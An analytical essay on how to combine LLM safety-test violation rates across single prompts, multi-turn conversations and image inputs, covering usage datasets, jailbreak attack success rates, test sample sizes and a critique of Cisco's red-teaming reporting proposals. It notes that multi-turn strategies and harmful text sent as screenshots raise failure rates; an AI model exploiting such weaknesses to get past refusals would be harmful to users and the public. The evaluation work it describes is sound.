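To combine violation rates from different interaction formats into one estimate, a developer needs to know what share of the model's use falls in each format. The shares must use the same unit as the rates, so rates of failed replies must be weighted by shares of replies, and rates of failed conversations by shares of conversations. The rates should also come from similar requests and the same grader. A developer can control both, but there is very little public data on how use is divided among formats.

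### How long conversations are

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations for *WildChat* by offering free access to OpenAI's models on a public website from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations averaged 2.52 turns. About 41% had more than one turn, and 3.7% had more than ten.

The multi-turn share of this use depends on whether it is measured in conversations or turns. The 59% of conversations with a single turn contributed only about 23% of all turns (0.59 ÷ 2.52), and multi-turn conversations contributed the other 77%. Suppose the violation rate is 1% for single prompts and 10% for conversations. The overall rate is then 4.7% using shares of conversations and 7.9% using shares of turns. The result is meaningful only if the shares use the same unit as the tester's count of violations.

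This problem also affects OpenAI's usage data. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled conversations and picked a message from each. OpenAI's later data sample messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight. Some of the reported shares differ as a result, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*.

The average conversation length differs in other collections. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 2.0 turns across a million conversations on a website where people could try and compare chatbots. *ShareChat* (2025) has an average of 4.62 turns across 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five platforms.

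A few very long chats can raise the average conversation length. In the part of ShareChat that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analysed, Gemini conversations had a mean of 11.2 exchanges but a median of 3. For Perplexity, an AI search service, the mean was 1.6 and the median was 1. A single-turn score therefore covers all of the conversation in at least half of the Perplexity chats in that sample, but only the first exchange of a typical Gemini chat.

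All of these sources leave out people or uses that matter for safety.

| Data | Main omissions |
|---|---|
| WildChat | Images, and people who used only the chatbot companies' own apps |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Most everyday users, since hobbyists and researchers dominated the site |
| ShareChat | Conversations that people kept private |
| OpenAI's usage data | Business accounts, under-18s, deleted chats, banned accounts, and people who opted out of model training |

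OpenAI has good privacy reasons for some of its exclusions, but the exclusions make the data less useful for estimating harm. Some of the most dangerous requests probably came from the banned accounts, and teenagers may face different risks than adults do.

In a separate study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) asked 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The 202,590 conversations run to February 2026. The donors were all recruited from a site for paid online micro-work, and two thirds were men, so they don't represent their countries either. But complete histories avoid the bias from people choosing which chats to share, and they show change over time. In all four countries, chats meant mainly for self-expression grew from a small fraction of use to around 20% or higher, so a usage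 mix measured in 2023 may already be out of date.

### How often people send images

There is even less data on image use. WildChat is text-only, as *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) notes. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) collected 230,000 conversations with vision-language models, but a dataset built from image use can't show how common it is.

*From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It studied 42,617 Microsoft Copilot sessions and 23,413 ChatGPT sessions in which someone uploaded an image. It compared these with an equal number of text-only sessions, so the sample can't be used to estimate the real ratio of image to text-only sessions. The Copilot sessions date from August and September 2024, soon after the product gained visual features, and exclude business and educational accounts.

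Ye and colleagues also had two people review 200 of the image sessions. On average, they judged that only 30% of the tasks needed the image and that the user could reasonably have done the rest with text alone. So even if we knew what share of sessions included images, that share would overstate how often the image was necessary. Tasks that don't need the image still belong in a safety test, because some models refuse less often when harmful text is sent as a screenshot.

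OpenAI has published hints about how much people use each format, but not each format's share of use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, breaks ChatGPT messages down by topic and by what the user wants, not by number of turns or image input. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* gives a figure of 7% for "multimedia", but that topic includes generating images, so the figure is not the share of messages with a picture attached. In November 2025, OpenAI put uploading an image first in a list of the top ways people use ChatGPT, ahead of web search, but the list in TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT's most popular features* (2025) has no percentages.

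Image input is clearly common enough to test, but these sources don't show whether it makes up 5% or 30% of use. A company that runs a chatbot can usually measure its own use by counting attachments and earlier turns in its logs. This doesn't require reading any messages, so OpenAI could probably add both counts to its public data with little risk to privacy.

### Why hard tests cannot forecast incidents

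An attack success rate would not forecast harm even with a perfect mix of formats, because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause violations, and most users never send anything like them.

The LMSYS data show how large the difference can be. Zheng and colleagues picked 50 of the most effective jailbreak conversations and measured how often each model's reply triggered OpenAI's moderation tool. They also report how many of each model's ordinary conversations on the site contained a flagged reply. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

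| Model | Flagged in the 50 chosen conversations | Flagged in all conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 16% | 0.18% | 90 |
| Claude 2 | 18% | 0.80% | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 1.24% | 27 |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 1.49% | 23 |
| Alpaca 13B | 74% | 3.38% | 22 |

For four of these 2023 models, the hard test gave a rate 22 to 27 times the rate in ordinary traffic. But dividing the hard-test rate by 25 to estimate the ordinary rate would overstate Llama 2's almost fourfold. The ratio also depends on who used the site, and would be higher on a service where fewer people try to provoke the model. The rates in the first column are imprecise too, because they come from only 50 chosen conversations.

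A forecast needs an estimate of how many hazardous requests arrive in the first place:

expected violations = N × h × Σ vₛ × pₛ

N is the number of requests, h is the share that are hazardous, vₛ is the share of those hazardous requests that come in format s, and pₛ is the violation rate on typical hazardous requests in that format. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 15% of them in conversations. If one conversational request in a thousand is hazardous, and the model fails on 2% of the hazardous ones people actually send, the expected number of violations in conversations is three. Multiplying the million requests by the 15% share and a 10% violation rate from a hard test would instead give 15,000.

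The hazardous share is hard to measure. Zhao and colleagues ran two automated classifiers on WildChat. At least one flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%, so the estimate changes almost threefold depending on whether one flag is enough or both are required. Such tools would also miss the man who asks for help cancelling dinner and rehoming his dog, because none of his messages is toxic.

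Rates from hard tests are still useful for comparing models, finding weaknesses and checking whether a fix worked.

### Averages, worst cases and tables

A developer can report the rates for different formats as an average weighted by use, as the rate in the worst format, or as a table of all of them. The choice can change which model looks safer, as in this example with two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
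|---|---|---|
| Single text prompt | 1% | 4% |
| Conversation | 10% | 4% |
| Image input | 8% | 4% |
| Average for a search tool (80% single prompts, 15% conversations, 5% images) | 2.7% | 4% |
| Average for a companion app (5%, 90%, 5%) | 9.5% | 4% |
| Worst format | 10% | 4% |

The weighted average suits an operator who knows how much of its service's use is in each format and wants to limit the total number of violations. By that measure, the search tool should use Model A and the companion app should use Model B. The average is a poor guide for anyone else, because its weights reflect the formats that one service's users choose.

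The worst format's failure rate is better for deciding whether a model can withstand people who look for its weak point. It also suits setting a minimum level of protection, when a low average would not excuse a high rate for users who hold long conversations. But it doesn't account for how rare that format is, and it tends to be too high when samples are small. If four formats all have a true rate of 5%, the highest of four noisy measurements will usually be above 5%. The worst measured rate can also be too low, since an attacker may find a format or strategy that nobody tested.

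A table is the best choice for a published report because the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what every customer will build. Customers can calculate either of the other summaries from a table, but they can't recover the table from an average. The table should give the number of tests, the unit of counting and the over-refusal rate for each format, and leave a blank for any format the developer did not test.

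If the shares are completely unknown, the overall rate can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest format rates:

min pₛ ≤ P ≤ max pₛ

For Model A, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. But if an operator knows that at least 60% of its traffic is single prompts, the rate is at most 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10%, or 4.6%. A rough count of the format mix can therefore be more useful than measuring any one rate more precisely.

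### How many tests each format needs

A test with no violations does not prove that the violation rate is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

| Tests with no violations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
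| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The formula assumes independent tests that resemble the use in question. A developer who sends 3,000 single text prompts and sees no violations can estimate that the violation rate for similar single prompts is below about 0.1%, but has not measured the rate for conversations. If conversations make up 5% of use and have a 10% violation rate, they add 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate, five times the bound the developer would publish.

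Testing more single prompts would barely lower the upper bound on the overall rate. With no conversation tests, the conversation rate could be 100%, so the bound is about 5.1% after 3,000 clean single prompts and 5.0% after 30,000. Adding just 60 clean conversations to the original 3,000 prompts would cut it to about 0.34%. The separate bounds for single prompts and conversations hold together with at least 90% confidence, not 95%. The 60 conversations need to be varied, because 60 versions of one script would provide much less evidence.

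If every test costs the same, the most precise weighted average comes from giving each format a number of tests proportional to wₛ × √(pₛ(1 − pₛ)), where wₛ is its share of use. For Model A in the search tool, conversations would get about 33% of the tests despite being 15% of use, and images would get 10%. A table has to support a separate conclusion about each format, so it needs closer to equal numbers of tests.

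Dividing the results further quickly increases the number of tests needed. Four formats and AILuminate's 12 hazard categories make 48 cells. Showing a failure rate below 1% in every cell takes about 300 tests with no failures per cell, or 14,400 in all, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes 144,000. Testing in five languages would multiply those totals by five.

Cells with few cases also produce false patterns. Suppose all 48 cells have a true violation rate of 5% and the tester runs five cases in each. About 11 cells will have at least one violation, and so a measured rate of 20% or more, while the other 37 will have none. A reader could easily mistake those 11 for the model's weak points. Conley and Chang, who had about five attacks per model in most subject categories, rightly recommend using such cells only to decide what to test next.

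### Cisco's three proposals

Conley and Chang propose that developers publish attack success rates for five families of conversational strategy with every release. They also want developers to delay deployment if results worsen in the weakest areas, and to review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

Reporting by strategy is the most useful of these. Two models with the same multi-turn average may fail in different ways, and a company whose product invites role-play needs to know if a model is weak against role-play attacks. Cisco's data has roughly 90 attacks per model and strategy, which is a manageable sample size. At a rate of 11%, the margin of error is about 6 points, small enough to detect large weaknesses but too large to detect small changes between releases. Conley and Chang left out a sixth family because it had too few attacks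 per model. Publishing these rates could show attackers where to start, so the public version should describe strategies broadly and keep the prompts private.

The check for worsening results covers the three prompt manipulations and three content types with the highest success rates. A rise of more than 3 points in any of them could trigger a review. Conley and Chang chose 3 points because it exceeds 2.11 points, the largest margin of error for any model's single-turn rate. But that margin is for all 2,006 prompts, and a single content type has fewer. Comparing two releases also combines the errors of both.

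If a category had a true violation rate of 28% and each release were tested on a fresh sample of 200 prompts, an unchanged model would appear to worsen by more than 3 points about a quarter of the time. With six categories, false alarms would be routine. Reducing the margin of error for the difference to 3 points would take around 1,700 prompts per category. Running the same prompts on both releases would reduce the noise and the number of prompts needed.

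A larger gap in the check is that all six areas come from the single-turn half of the study, so a release that became much worse in conversations could pass. A company adopting this proposal should add the conversational strategies its model handles worst and, if the model accepts images, the image types it handles worst. It should also choose the areas from its own model's results, because Cisco's list reflects an average over 15 models.

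The 15-point rule identifies models whose single-turn scores are a poor guide to their behaviour in conversations. It flagged eight of Cisco's 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. But it can give perverse results as a test of safety. A model with failure rates of 10% and 24% would pass, while one with rates of 4% and 20% would be flagged even though it is safer in both formats. A model that failed 60% of the time in both formats would also pass.

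The same problem appears in the real results. All five Claude models passed, even though Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose fivefold, while Nova 2 Lite was flagged despite having the lowest multi-turn rate. Nova 2 Lite's 34% single-turn rate is a reasonable basis for reviewing it, but the gap is not. Conley and Chang explain how they chose the 3-point threshold but not the 15-point one. A better rule would set a maximum acceptable rate for each format, require the upper bound to fall below it, and treat a large gap only as a sign that one score can't replace the other.

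None of the three proposals limits over-refusal, so a developer could satisfy them all by making the model refuse more. Over-refusal should be measured separately in each format, because just adding a blank image raised one model's refusals of harmless requests from 50% to 78%. The reports should also specify the model's configuration. Conley and Chang call for developers to disclose how settings such as reasoning modes affect safety, and Anthropic's results show that a system prompt can matter as much.

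Multi-turn tests also require more model calls. In a five-turn test with an automated attacker, the attacker, the model and the grader may each run five times, for a total of 15 calls, compared with two for a prewritten single prompt. A small developer could reasonably start with a few hundred varied conversations and expand only where it finds failures.

Any published target also encourages developers to train for it. Conley and Chang point out that fixing one manipulation, in which 37.5% of attacks succeeded, could noticeably improve the overall single-turn score. The model would be safer against that manipulation, but the score would make the improvement look broader than it was. Keeping prompts secret, using new attacks for each release and keeping the attackers out of training all reduce the problem. Conley and Chang also cite *Safetywashing*, a 2024 meta-analysis which found that scores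 on fixed attacks tend to rise with a model's general ability, while scores against changing attacks do so much less. If that still holds, adaptive tests are more likely to show whether safety itself has improved.

### What developers report and what the rules require

Some developers already report part of such a table. Anthropic's recent system cards report single-turn and multi-turn scores separately. OpenAI's system cards cover conversations and, for GPT-5, text combined with images. Neither company uses matched requests across the formats.

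OpenAI's results are also spread over many documents. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, another addendum for Luna dated 29 October, an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra, and separate cards for GPT-Live-1.1 and ChatGPT Images 2.6. Frequent updates are good practice, but buyers could compare releases more easily if each included the same short table of formats.

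AILuminate only partly covers formats beyond single-turn text, with 400 image-and-text prompts in its draft jailbreak benchmark. Even if a model had no violations on those prompts, the upper bound on its violation rate would be about 0.75%. A test of that size therefore couldn't support a grade like "Excellent" in the general benchmark, which requires a rate below 0.1%. The 12,000 official text prompts are enough to support such a grade overall, but the 1,000 in each hazard category are too few to support it for a single category.

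Government frameworks call for testing without specifying the format, according to Conley and Chang's May 2026 review. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for adversarial testing in its AI Risk Management Framework and the framework's generative AI profile. Its planned Cyber AI Profile connects the framework to its cybersecurity guidance. None of these documents specifies whether to test with single prompts or conversations, or requires separate results for each strategy. NIST's framework is also voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to publish anything.

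Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring but not every chatbot. Conley and Chang say these provisions take effect in December 2027, and they find the same lack of detail about formats in them. If they are right, a company could run thousands of single-turn attacks, test no conversations or images, and still describe its system as adversarially tested. Technical standards could prevent this by requiring, before the provisions take effect, a result and its sample size for every format the product accepts.
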